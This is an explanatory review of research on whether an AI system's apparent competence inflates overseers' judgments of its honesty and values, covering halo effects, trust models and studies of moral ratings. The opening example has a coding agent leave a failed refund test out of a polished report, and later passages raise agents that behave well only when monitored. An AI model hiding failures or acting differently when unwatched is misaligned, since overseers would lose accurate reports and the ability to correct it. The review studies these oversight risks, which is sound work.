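# Perceived competence and overseers' judgments of an AI system's honesty and values

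## What overseers judge when they judge an AI system

The people who supervise an AI system, its overseers, judge both how able it is and whether it is honest and well-intentioned. They include the raters who score its answers during training, the auditors who examine it before release, the officials who write rules for it and the users who decide whether to act on its advice. Their impression of its ability, called its perceived competence, comes largely from its output, which in current systems is fluent and often expert. Psychologists and AI researchers have asked whether that impression also raises overseers' opinion of the system's honesty and values, and whether it should. This matters because an overseer who thinks well of a system's character has less reason to check its work, and an able system with bad aims can do more damage than a less able one.

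### Four judgments about one report

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to repair an online shop's refund code. The agent rewrites the code and runs 200 tests. One test fails because, under certain conditions, a customer receives the same refund twice. The agent then gives the company a two-page report that clearly explains the original fault, lists the changes in a table, and says that the new code passes the tests for single refunds, partial refunds and cancelled orders. That statement is true, but the report doesn't mention the failed test.

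The engineer who receives this report can judge the agent's ability fairly easily, because anyone can run the code, and passing 199 of 200 tests is evidence of skill. To judge accuracy, meaning whether the report's statements are true, the engineer has to compare them with the test log. Here each statement matches the log, but a reader would still form a false belief about the code.

An agent's honesty depends on what it had reason to believe and whether it disclosed what matters. Suppose an agent gives an engineer a two-page report that omits a failed test. The omission is dishonest if the agent had processed the log entry for that test, even if the rest of the report is true. But if a software fault cut the log short before it reached the agent, the report is honest, though misleading. The report is identical in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from it alone whether the agent was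 honest.

The agent's values are what its behaviour aims at, including when no one is checking, and a single omission is weak evidence about them. The agent may have been following an instruction to keep reports short. Its training may have rewarded reports of success, so that it drops bad news wherever it can, or it may have some goal that requires the code to go live. The agent would behave differently on other tasks under each explanation, so the engineer would have to look at those tasks, preferably including some in which the agent had no sign that anyone was watching. Whether the agent is aligned, meaning that its values and conduct match what its developers and users intend, depends on which explanation is right.

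The report's polish is evidence of writing ability and perhaps of care. It has no obvious bearing on why the failed test is missing. But the engineer reads the whole report at once and, without a reason to open the log, has nothing else to judge by.

### Trust in ability and trust in character

In 1995 three management researchers published a model of trust between people that later work on machines still draws on. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In their model, trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust and on three qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its figures but keep that analyst away from an important customer. Benevolence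 is the other party's wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a colleague who pursues profit at all costs does not normally qualify, however consistent they are. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* makes a similar division, resting a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill.

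The three grounds can vary independently, though they may be related. The researchers gave the example of an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague who knows the profession and the company is able to help. But that knowledge, however extensive, doesn't determine whether the colleague will help or will one day use a confided mistake against the employee.

Accuracy is not one of these grounds because it is a property of statements rather than of the party making them. Honesty falls under integrity. An AI system's values involve both integrity and benevolence, and a system can show one without the other. For example, an agent that hides a failed test to spare its user bad news shows something like benevolence without integrity. In this model, trust is also distinct from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and that predictability makes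 people unwilling to bring any. Cooperation doesn't require trust either when a powerful supervisor would punish a betrayal. Similarly, overseers who have seen an AI system behave well only under monitoring have reason to expect good conduct under monitoring, but they need other grounds to expect it without monitoring.

According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), early models of trust in automation dealt only with reliability, robustness, capability and predictability. Advances in AI later widened the field to include the intentions people ascribe to a machine and the ethics of its actions. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire that covers both ability and morality. To find out how people divide up trust, Ullman asked 92 participants to sort 41 trust-related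 terms into two to six groups. Nearly three quarters made at least four groups, although making fewer would have been less work. The terms formed five clusters: reliable and competent, which the researchers place on the performance side of trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent, which they place on the moral side. The questionnaire has four items for each cluster, and raters can answer "Does Not Fit" if they think asking about a particular machine's integrity makes no sense.

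People therefore have the concepts to judge ability and character separately, but it is less clear that they do so when they judge a particular machine. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the five subscales often correlate above .50, and that statistical analysis of actual ratings typically finds only two factors, performance and moral.

Judgments of competence and of moral character overlap. Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), analysed the answers of 759 online participants who read a short description of a robot, rated it, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one version the robot selected airport travellers for pat-downs. Some participants read that it used to complete this task 7 times in 10 and now completed it either 10 times or 4 times. Others read that it had begun to disregard the airport's procedures. Ratings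 of reliability and capability moved together, as did ratings of ethics and sincerity, which supports the division in two. But every subscale responded to both kinds of evidence. The change in reliability accounted for between 6 and 24 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the subscale, and the change in ethical conduct for between 13 and 23 per cent.

This result is close to the effect at issue, because information about performance changed moral ratings, but it is weak evidence for that effect. The participants were lay people judging fictional robots from a sentence or two, and they may have seen a security robot that does its job 4 times in 10 as failing in a duty, which is partly a moral complaint. In the final study of Ullman's dissertation, information about kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than ratings on the other subscales, so raters seem able to separate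 these judgments when the evidence is clearly about one of them.

### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the halo effect when an impression of one trait influences ratings of others. The term comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 reported on ratings of military personnel. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When a single judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at .58 with those for leadership, .51 with physique and .64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) When eight judges rated the same men, ratings for general ability as an officer had an average correlation of .67 with those for flying ability, a highly specialised skill.

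The textbook's explanation is that a judge who likes a man rates him high on every favourable quality. The figure for character is the most relevant to overseers, because it relates perceived intelligence to perceived moral quality. It is also hard to interpret, because cleverer cadets may really have had better characters, or their conduct may have given the judge good reason to think so. The figure for physique is more suspicious, because it is hard to see why intelligence and build would be so closely correlated.

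Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations of this sort could not show that the effect exists, so they ran an experiment. They filmed two interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a fairly pronounced accent. In one he was warm, respected his students and welcomed discussion. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one interview, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

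On an eight-point scale, liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same man's appearance and mannerisms irritating. The warm group was split about evenly on his accent, which irritated nearly everyone in the cold group.

All of this assumes that the instructor looked and moved the same way in both films. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. The silent films could not test his accent, which he might have softened while playing the warm part. The students in the main experiment also misjudged what had influenced their ratings. Most of those asked whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings denied it.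 Students who had seen the cold version tended to get the influence backwards, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. An overseer's sincere assurance that good prose did not affect a verdict is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

Nisbett and Wilson varied warmth, however, and measured opinions of looks and speech, so the step from competence to honesty needs its own experiments. Their distinction between a weak and a strong form of the effect does carry over. In the weak form, a judge who knows little about a trait fills the gap from a general impression, as when an engineer who never sees the test log assumes the agent was candid. In the strong form, the general impression alters a judgment that the judge already has enough information to make. This happens when an engineer has read the log, knows that the agent processed the failed test, and still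 rates it as honest because the report is so good. Giving that engineer more evidence may not help.

### Inflation, and why a correlation does not show it

A rater who infers good character from intelligence need not be wrong, provided the two really do go together in whatever the rater is judging. For AI systems the usual starting point is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), drew the consequence that knowing an agent to be highly intelligent does not allow anyone to presume it moral. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, so it leaves room for a correlation between intelligence and good values among the systems that companies actually build, as Myers and Everett (2026)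 point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*

A usable definition of the suspected error should therefore not assume that competence is worthless as evidence. Inflation, in the sense used here, is the rise in a rating of honesty or values when only a system's apparent competence changes and its actual conduct stays fixed. If *R* is the rating, *C* the apparent competence and *B* the conduct, then

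$$\text{inflation} = E[R \mid C=\text{high},\, B] - E[R \mid C=\text{low},\, B]$$

where *E* stands for the average over raters. In the refund case, a researcher could give two groups of engineers the same code, the same log and the same list of disclosed and undisclosed tests, and vary only whether the report is assured or halting. If the first group gave the agent 5.5 out of 7 for honesty and the second gave it 4.5, inflation would be one point. The definition does not settle which group came nearer the truth, since clumsy prose might have made the second too harsh. It also excludes a result that experiments on AI report far more often, a greater readiness to believe or accept an answer. People may accept an answer because they think the system well informed, with no change in their view of its honesty.

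Why not simply check whether ratings of competence and honesty rise together? Imagine an auditor with ten agents to examine. Five write good code and disclose every failed test; five write bad code and hide their failures. An auditor who judges honesty strictly from the logs will produce two sets of ratings that correlate perfectly, with no inflation whatever. More generally, suppose that a rating of honesty depends on the system's actual honesty *H* with weight *a*, on apparent competence with weight *k*, and on influences unrelated to either. Then

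$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,C) = a\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,C) + k\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

Only *k* causes inflation. The covariance on the left, which determines the sign of the correlation, can be positive when *k* is zero if more capable systems happen to be more honest. It can also be zero when *k* is large, if more capable systems are less honest. Holding conduct fixed removes the first term on the right, leaving only the influence of appearance.

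Research on job performance ratings ran into the same difficulty. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) separated true halo, the real correlation between people's qualities, from halo error, which comes from a rater's general impression. They found no relationship between the two. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review, proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research because such studies had not separated true halo from halo error.

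Gabrieli, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Generalizability and Stability of the Halo Effect*, still used the correlation between two ratings as the strength of the halo. They had 380 people rate 64 photographed faces for attractiveness and trustworthiness, and found a correlation of .676. But their question about attractiveness was "How much do you like this person?", and liking a stranger's face may already include some trust, so part of the correlation could come from the overlap between the questions.

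Judgments of character can also influence judgments of competence. Myers and Everett cite a 2018 study in which people judged those who had acted immorally to be less competent, even though they said moral character should not count in assessing job performance. The two judgments can also correlate across raters when neither influences the other. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty, brawny men and a drama student who likes witty, lean ones. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each rater will give the men he likes high ratings for both likability and looks. Similarly, one auditor could take brevity as a sign of both skill and candour, while another takes thoroughness as a sign of both.

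An experiment avoids these problems only if it changes apparent competence and nothing else, which is hard to do. A better-written report may also disclose more, so that the agent's conduct changes along with its style. Describing an AI system as highly intelligent may suggest that it is useful or carefully tested. Myers and Everett, whose nine studies found that lay people inferred morality from machine intelligence, met this problem in early pilots that conveyed intelligence through a breakthrough in vaccine research. They switched to more general descriptions because a vaccine also benefits people.

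## Do people infer good morals from intelligence?

On average, people expect an AI to be more moral if they read that it is highly intelligent than if they read that it is not. The main evidence is nine online studies by Myers and Everett, who analysed answers from 3,895 lay people in Britain. Participants read a short text about an imaginary AI and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous it was, but did not rate its honesty separately. Myers and Everett preregistered their predictions and main analyses before collecting data, although their supplement is inconsistent about whether they did so for Study 1a.

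### OmegaAI and Tom

In Study 1a, 695 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had used many tests and found the agent's intelligence extremely high, and others read that the experts had found it very low. Two other groups read the same about the agent's morality. All participants were asked to assume that these assessments were entirely correct. They then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

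OmegaAI's average morality rating was 2.55 when its intelligence was low and 3.49 when it was high. Tom's averages were 4.25 and 4.85. Myers and Everett report a partial eta squared of 0.11 for the effect across both agents, meaning that the level of intelligence accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in moral ratings that remained after setting aside the general difference between Tom and OmegaAI. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the high-intelligence OmegaAI would give it a higher moral rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the low-intelligence version about 70 per cent of the time.

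People thought intelligence made OmegaAI morally better, but even the clever version scored below the middle of the scale. On a separate question, they rated it as less moral than the average person.

A comparison between groups can't show whether any one person would change their mind, so 739 people in Study 1b rated an agent before and after its intelligence suddenly increased. OmegaAI started with very low intelligence and became drastically more intelligent after a breakthrough in machine learning. Tom became more intelligent by taking a new pill. OmegaAI's moral rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, and Tom's from 3.99 to 4.22. Myers and Everett argue that people must have inferred morality from intelligence, not merely assumed that the two tend to occur together, because only the agent's intelligence changed in the text.

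In Study 3, 365 participants read the same kind of story and then used a slider to rate how much the breakthrough itself had changed each of the agent's qualities, from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). Participants who gave OmegaAI a positive score for moral qualities were therefore explicitly endorsing the idea that the breakthrough in intelligence had improved those qualities.

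The effect on moral ratings was smallest where the starting point was most realistic. In Pilot C, OmegaAI began as an AI comparable to ChatGPT and became superintelligent, and its moral rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. But its perceived intelligence also rose by only about one point, compared with a gap of four points in Study 1a. In five of the six studies that asked a single question about morality, the moral rating of OmegaAI (or of AI in general, in Pilot A) rose by 0.20 to 0.33 points for each extra point of perceived intelligence. The exception was Pilot B, at 0.51, which used the vaccine story that Myers and Everett later dropped. If overseers respond as these readers did, a modest difference in perceived intelligence between two capable models would shift their moral ratings by only a fraction of a point.

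### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

A question about how moral an AI is can mean several things. It may be about moral competence, the ability to understand moral norms, foresee moral consequences and explain moral judgments. More intelligence could reasonably improve that, because an agent has to understand that a kick hurts a dog before it can see why kicking one is wrong. It is less clear why intelligence should improve moral motivation, the drive to act on those norms. A reader might even take "moral" to mean capable of right and wrong, which describes bad people as well as good ones. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which people rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities, and those rated higher in mental agency also tended to be rated higher in moral agency.

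Myers and Everett therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately in their last three studies. For competence, they asked how well the agent knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could justify its actions. For motivation, they asked how concerned it was to avoid harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were, so that they wouldn't count wisdom or kindness as part of it.

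In Study 2b, which used the sudden breakthrough, ratings of OmegaAI's moral competence rose from 2.22 to 4.73 and ratings of its moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51. Ratings of Tom's motivation rose from 3.94 to 4.78. Myers and Everett report the change in motivation as *d* = 1.07 for OmegaAI and *d* = 0.56 for Tom, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they varied between raters. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of raters would have raised their motivation rating for OmegaAI and about 71 per cent for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose from 2.48 to 4.52 (*d* = 1.05), while trust in Tom hardly changed.

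OmegaAI's motivation rating rose more than Tom's partly because it started lower. People rated the unintelligent Tom near the middle of the scale, perhaps because they assume that a slow-witted man is about as decent as anyone else. After the change, the two ratings were close. In Study 2a, where separate groups read about high and low intelligence, the effect on motivation was almost the same for OmegaAI (*d* = 0.89) as for Tom (*d* = 0.88).

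When asked directly in Study 3, people expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to rise by an average of 14 points out of a possible 50, compared with 19 for moral competence and 43 for intelligence. The effect size for motivation (*d* = 0.92) is large by the usual standards of psychology. It reflects wide agreement that motivation would rise, but the expected rise was only a third as big as the one for intelligence.

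Participants did distinguish between knowledge and motivation. In Study 3, those who expected a bigger gain in moral motivation also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness. But among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected more moral competence tended to expect slightly less trustworthiness. Myers and Everett attribute this to wariness of an agent that gains moral knowledge without becoming more caring. These are correlations between participants' answers, so they don't show that one judgment caused another.

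The measure of motivation includes a question about fairness that is partly about whether the agent is unbiased and impartial, which participants could interpret as a question about accuracy. Some of the measured rise in motivation may therefore reflect a rise in perceived competence.

### Ratings of danger

People mostly didn't fear a more intelligent AI less, which suggests that they didn't simply think better of it. The table gives the AI's average ratings in the eight studies that used seven-point scales, taken from the supplement by Myers and Everett. Each cell lists the figure for lower intelligence first.

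| Study | Lower and higher intelligence | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Pessimistic or optimistic forecasts about AI in general | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B | Failure or success at a vaccine task | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C | Like ChatGPT, then superintelligent | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D | Basic autonomous agent, then superintelligent | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
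| Study 1a | Very low or extremely high | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b | Very low, then drastically raised | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | Low or high ability to achieve goals | 2.77 → 4.03 (motivation) | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | Low ability to achieve goals, then drastically raised | 2.76 → 4.51 (motivation) | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

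Perceived danger rose clearly in Pilots A, C and D. It also rose in Study 3, where people expected OmegaAI to become 13 points more dangerous and 18 points more trustworthy. It barely changed in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a. It fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, but those two results are inconclusive because the data are about equally probable whether or not intelligence had an effect.

Myers and Everett write in their discussion that greater intelligence raised trustworthiness in all their studies, but in Pilot C trust fell slightly. They also write that higher intelligence reduced fear only of humans, but in their tables Tom's average danger rating was higher when he was more intelligent in every study that included him, although in Study 1a the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

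Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence can raise or lower these ratings, because a cleverer AI seems more able to do harm but also better motivated. In the table's starting ratings, people judged the very unintelligent OmegaAI of the later studies more dangerous (4.4 to 4.7) than the AI comparable to ChatGPT in Pilot C (4.1), perhaps because they expected it to blunder. If so, greater intelligence would remove one kind of danger while adding another, and the total could go either way. The form of the question also seems to matter. Studies 2b and 3 gave people much the same story, yet perceived danger fell slightly when people rated OmegaAI before and after the breakthrough, and rose when Myers and Everett asked them how much it had changed.

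Trust and perceived risk also go together outside Britain. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) analysed a national survey of 10,294 Chinese adults. People who believed that automated technology was benevolent saw less risk in AI, but people who were generally more ready to trust it saw both more benefits and more risks.

A higher moral rating therefore does not necessarily make an overseer less careful. An auditor might credit a capable model with better motives and still examine it closely, because its mistakes or misdeeds would do more harm. None of the nine studies measured how much anyone would check.

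### Why people might make the inference

Myers and Everett conclude that the halo effect can't be the whole explanation, although that would be the simplest account. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

Myers and Everett point out that making an agent more moral raised its intelligence rating by more than making it more intelligent raised its morality rating. In Study 1b, however, this was true only of Tom. OmegaAI's intelligence rating rose by 0.99 after a moral breakthrough, and its moral rating rose by 1.11 after a breakthrough in intelligence. Pilot D does show the asymmetry for an AI, but its story of moral improvement contrasted the new system with an earlier version that struggled with basic questions, which suggests a gain in intelligence too. Myers and Everett also note that ratings of moral competence rose more than ratings of moral motivation. A halo effect could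 also produce that pattern if it acts more strongly on qualities closer in meaning to intelligence.

The danger ratings are better evidence. A halo effect should make a more intelligent OmegaAI seem safer, but people in Study 3 expected it to become more dangerous as well as better motivated and more trustworthy. A halo effect is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though it could still have contributed.

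People may instead have a theory about how morality works in machines. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as natural and intuitive, but think that a machine has to work out what is right, which a more intelligent machine would do better. This explains the large effect on moral competence well. It would explain the effect on motivation only if people also believed something like Socrates' view that whoever knows what is good will do it. Or people may think that an agent can't care about harm until it understands what harm is. Moral ratings should then level off once an AI is clever enough to understand harm. The small rise in Pilot C, where OmegaAI started out comparable to ChatGPT, is slight evidence that ratings don't level off.

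Participants may also have assumed that a company able to build a highly intelligent AI would take care over its ethics. Myers and Everett think this fits poorly with the results for Tom, whom no company designed, and with the breakthroughs, which the stories presented as advances in intelligence alone. Neither objection is strong, because the inference about Tom could have a separate cause and people could easily imagine that OmegaAI's developers were still looking after its ethics. A researcher could test the idea by telling some participants that the developers had done no safety work, but Myers and Everett did not do this.

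The remaining explanation is anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. People may think that intelligence and good character go together in humans, and carry that belief over to machines. If so, the inference should be at least as strong for Tom as for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett doubt this explanation because the inference was stronger for OmegaAI in Studies 1b and 2b. But there was no clear difference in Studies 1a, 2a and 3, and in Studies 1b and 2b Tom became cleverer by taking a pill, which people may object to in itself.

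*Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments in which people read about brain implants that affected memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. They generally approved of implants that treated an ailment, and even of those that brought someone to the best human level, but were more opposed to superhuman enhancement. Myers and Everett treat this as a contrary result, because the study linked superhuman intelligence in humans to immorality and dehumanisation. They suggest that enhancing a human raises concerns about purity and naturalness that don't apply to AI.

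The conflict is smaller than it appears. Koverola and colleagues asked whether people approved of the implants and thought them fair, and how much they dehumanised the people who had them. Someone can disapprove of an implant without expecting its owner to behave badly. In Study 1b, the pill gave Tom superhuman intelligence, and his moral rating still rose slightly. But if unease about the pill kept that rise small, OmegaAI's bigger rise is poor evidence against anthropomorphism.

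### Chatbots that people can use

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, most of them young adults, took part in more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. The conversations were about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

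Participants trusted the maximally competent chatbot 2.3 points more than the minimally competent one, and most of that difference was between minimal and medium competence. Competence also raised relational ratings. For example, participants felt about 0.8 points more similar to the maximally competent chatbot. Warmth affected how human the chatbot seemed, but competence had no clear effect. Competence can therefore improve how people relate to a chatbot without making it seem more human, which is some evidence against anthropomorphism as the explanation. Anthropomorphism is still possible, because people might apply what they know about humans to a chatbot that they don't describe as human-like. The study also provides little evidence about perceived values, because participants rated trust only in general terms. They may have trusted the competent chatbot simply because they thought its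 answers were right.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, measured trust in an AI assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence separately. They showed 270 American users a Reddit page with the assistant built in. For some users the assistant only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of all users also saw a short explanation of its output. Users who rated the assistant as more intelligent rated it higher on all three kinds of trust. Those who also saw it as more person-like tended to think it more benevolent, but not reliably more able or principled.

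Those are correlations. In the experiment, users noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation reliably raised perceived intelligence or any kind of trust. The experiment therefore can't show whether raising perceived intelligence would raise perceived integrity. It does suggest that a product's visible features are a much weaker signal of intelligence than a statement that experts have found an AI extremely intelligent.

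Moral judgments also matter more to trust in some AI systems than in others. For a 2026 preprint, *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional*, Claessens and Everett asked people about 20 AI systems. According to the summary in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), judgments of performance and of morality both predicted overall trust, but performance was the stronger predictor for systems such as Google Maps and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. An unfounded belief in a system's good morals would presumably raise trust most in systems like the drones. But people don't always infer good morals from competence. Everett and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, yet people distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral.

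### From survey participants to overseers

Myers and Everett's studies are hard to apply to people who supervise real systems. The text in Study 1a ended by asking what participants expected of OmegaAI "given" its high or low intelligence. This wording encouraged them to base their expectations on its intelligence, which they might not have done unprompted. They also had no other information to use, so any halo effect would be what Nisbett and Wilson describe as the weak kind, in which a general impression fills in for missing information. An auditor would also have test results and logs, and these studies can't show whether an impression of intelligence would still sway that auditor's verdict.

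The participants also had nothing at stake. They rated an AI that didn't exist, and nobody asked them to rely on it, approve its release or decide how closely to watch it. Nearly all the evidence on moral motivation comes from British volunteers on one survey website, and Myers and Everett call for studies in other cultures.

None of the participants took part as an overseer, and the evidence on expertise is thin. In Pilots A and B and Study 1a, people who said they were more familiar with AI made the inference about as much as others did. In Pilot C, the more familiar participants tended to give lower moral ratings after the breakthrough, whether it had improved OmegaAI's intelligence or its morality. Some of the later studies included a short quiz on AI, but in Study 2b most people answered every question correctly, so the quiz could hardly distinguish between levels of knowledge. One question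 asked which of several customer-service tools uses AI (a chatbot), which someone could answer without knowing how to audit a model.

The participants in these nine studies never read anything OmegaAI wrote, so their ratings reflect only what they inferred from a report of its intelligence. Overseers also read what a model writes, which might affect their impression of it.

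## When articulate moral reasoning is taken for good values

Suppose the engineer in the refund case asked the coding agent whether a programmer may leave a failed test out of a report. The agent would probably say no and explain that an unreported fault could cost the shop money. That answer would be evidence of moral competence, because the agent has recognised a norm and given reasons for it. It would be much weaker evidence of moral motivation, since an agent can explain why a failed test belongs in a report and still leave it out.

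An engineer who trusts the agent's next report more because of this answer is relying on the agent's moral reasoning, whereas the readers of the OmegaAI stories relied on the AI's general intelligence. Moral reasoning is easier than general intelligence to mistake for evidence of good character, because it is about morality.

### GPT-4's moral judgments, read blind

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) studied how people rate moral reasoning when they don't know that a machine produced it. They used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, chosen to favour neither the human nor the machine answers. Some of the behaviour was harmful (a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint) and some was merely improper (someone wears a T-shirt to a funeral). They asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain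 why each act was or wasn't wrong, and picked the best answers. They then put the same questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and kept its first answer to each.

A sample of 286 American adults read the answers in pairs. They compared each pair on ten qualities, choosing one answer or stating no preference. Some questions were about the text, such as which response they agreed with more, and others were about the author, such as which responder was more virtuous and which was the better person.

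For each quality, GPT-4's lead is the number of pairs in which a participant chose its answer minus the number in which they chose the student's. Out of ten pairs, its average lead was 2.96 for intelligence, 2.10 for agreement, 1.54 for trustworthiness, 1.17 for virtue and 1.08 for being the better person. There was no reliable difference for compassion.

Readers therefore thought better of the character of whoever wrote GPT-4's answers, but the lead on character was little more than a third of the lead on intelligence. The result for compassion also matters, because compassion is close to what Myers and Everett counted as moral motivation. Readers may have thought the writer had sounder principles without thinking the writer cared more about anyone.

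The participants also thought they were rating people. Only seven guessed that a machine had written any of the answers before Aharoni and colleagues told them, and more than half thought that undergraduates had written them. Once they knew, 80 per cent picked out the computer's answer in more than half of the pairs, but they didn't rate the writers' characters again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have thought as well of a writer they knew was GPT-4.

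It is also unclear what the readers were responding to. In the robbery pair, the student objected that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 appealed to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both condemned the robbery, as nearly anyone would, so the preference must have come from the reasons or the wording. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes it to the wording. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar on both sides and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", but GPT-4's answers were still about a quarter longer. They accept that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer an author's meaning from the choice of words. Measuring inflation requires changing only the presentation, but here style and content varied together, so the leads on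 virtue and character do not measure it.

### Advice compared with a columnist's

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues first had 501 people rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, against those of ordinary people. They then compared advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

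Participants rated the advice but not the adviser's character. A client can trust a lawyer's advice entirely while suspecting that the lawyer cares only about the fee. The study is therefore better evidence that people value what a model writes about ethics than that they think the model is good.

Some of GPT-4o's advantage may have come from its style. In the 2026 paper *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers took 20 questions from the same column and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Ethics experts, business students and lay people either rated how useful the advice would be or chose between the two versions. Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that the result was nearly a tie. All three groups leaned slightly towards GPT-4, but only the lay people's preference was statistically significant.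 Matching the style may have removed most of the advantage, although this study also used an older model and different raters. It is one of the few studies to include experts, but they also judged only the advice.

### Doubts about machine morality

Overseers, unlike the readers in the blind test, know that a machine wrote what they are reading, and people tend to doubt that machines are good at moral judgment. In three studies with 200 participants in all, Oliveira, Brands and colleagues (2024, *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*) showed people written impressions of others' behaviour and asked how plausible it was that an AI had produced them. Participants generally found an AI a more plausible source for comments on competence than for comments on morality, though in one study this held only for comments on good behaviour. The difference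 persisted through the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. The studies tested what people think of an AI's ability to judge others, which is part of moral competence, but not what they think of its motives.

*A moral Turing test*, a 2026 study, found that participants agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. People may rate a justification lower when they think a machine wrote it, or they may guess that a human wrote it because they agree with it. Any such distrust of machines may also fade with exposure. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people trusted AI's ethical guidance more as they saw more of it, and professional overseers see a lot of it.

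In another experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, either through a humanlike robot or on a web page. They rated both versions highly for morality and moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but hesitated to rely on such systems in future. They also criticized Delphi for giving verdicts without reasons. Current chatbots readily give reasons, so they may escape that criticism whether or not those reasons explain how they reached their verdicts.

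A capable manner does not guarantee a good moral impression either. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Zhao had 447 people in China chat with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm and used emojis with some participants and was formal, logical and efficient with others. It then gave a prepared answer to a moral dilemma, either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause harm at all. Participants rated its moral agency (its ability to make deliberate choices and be accountable for them), its capacity for moral emotion, and its competence, benevolence and integrity.

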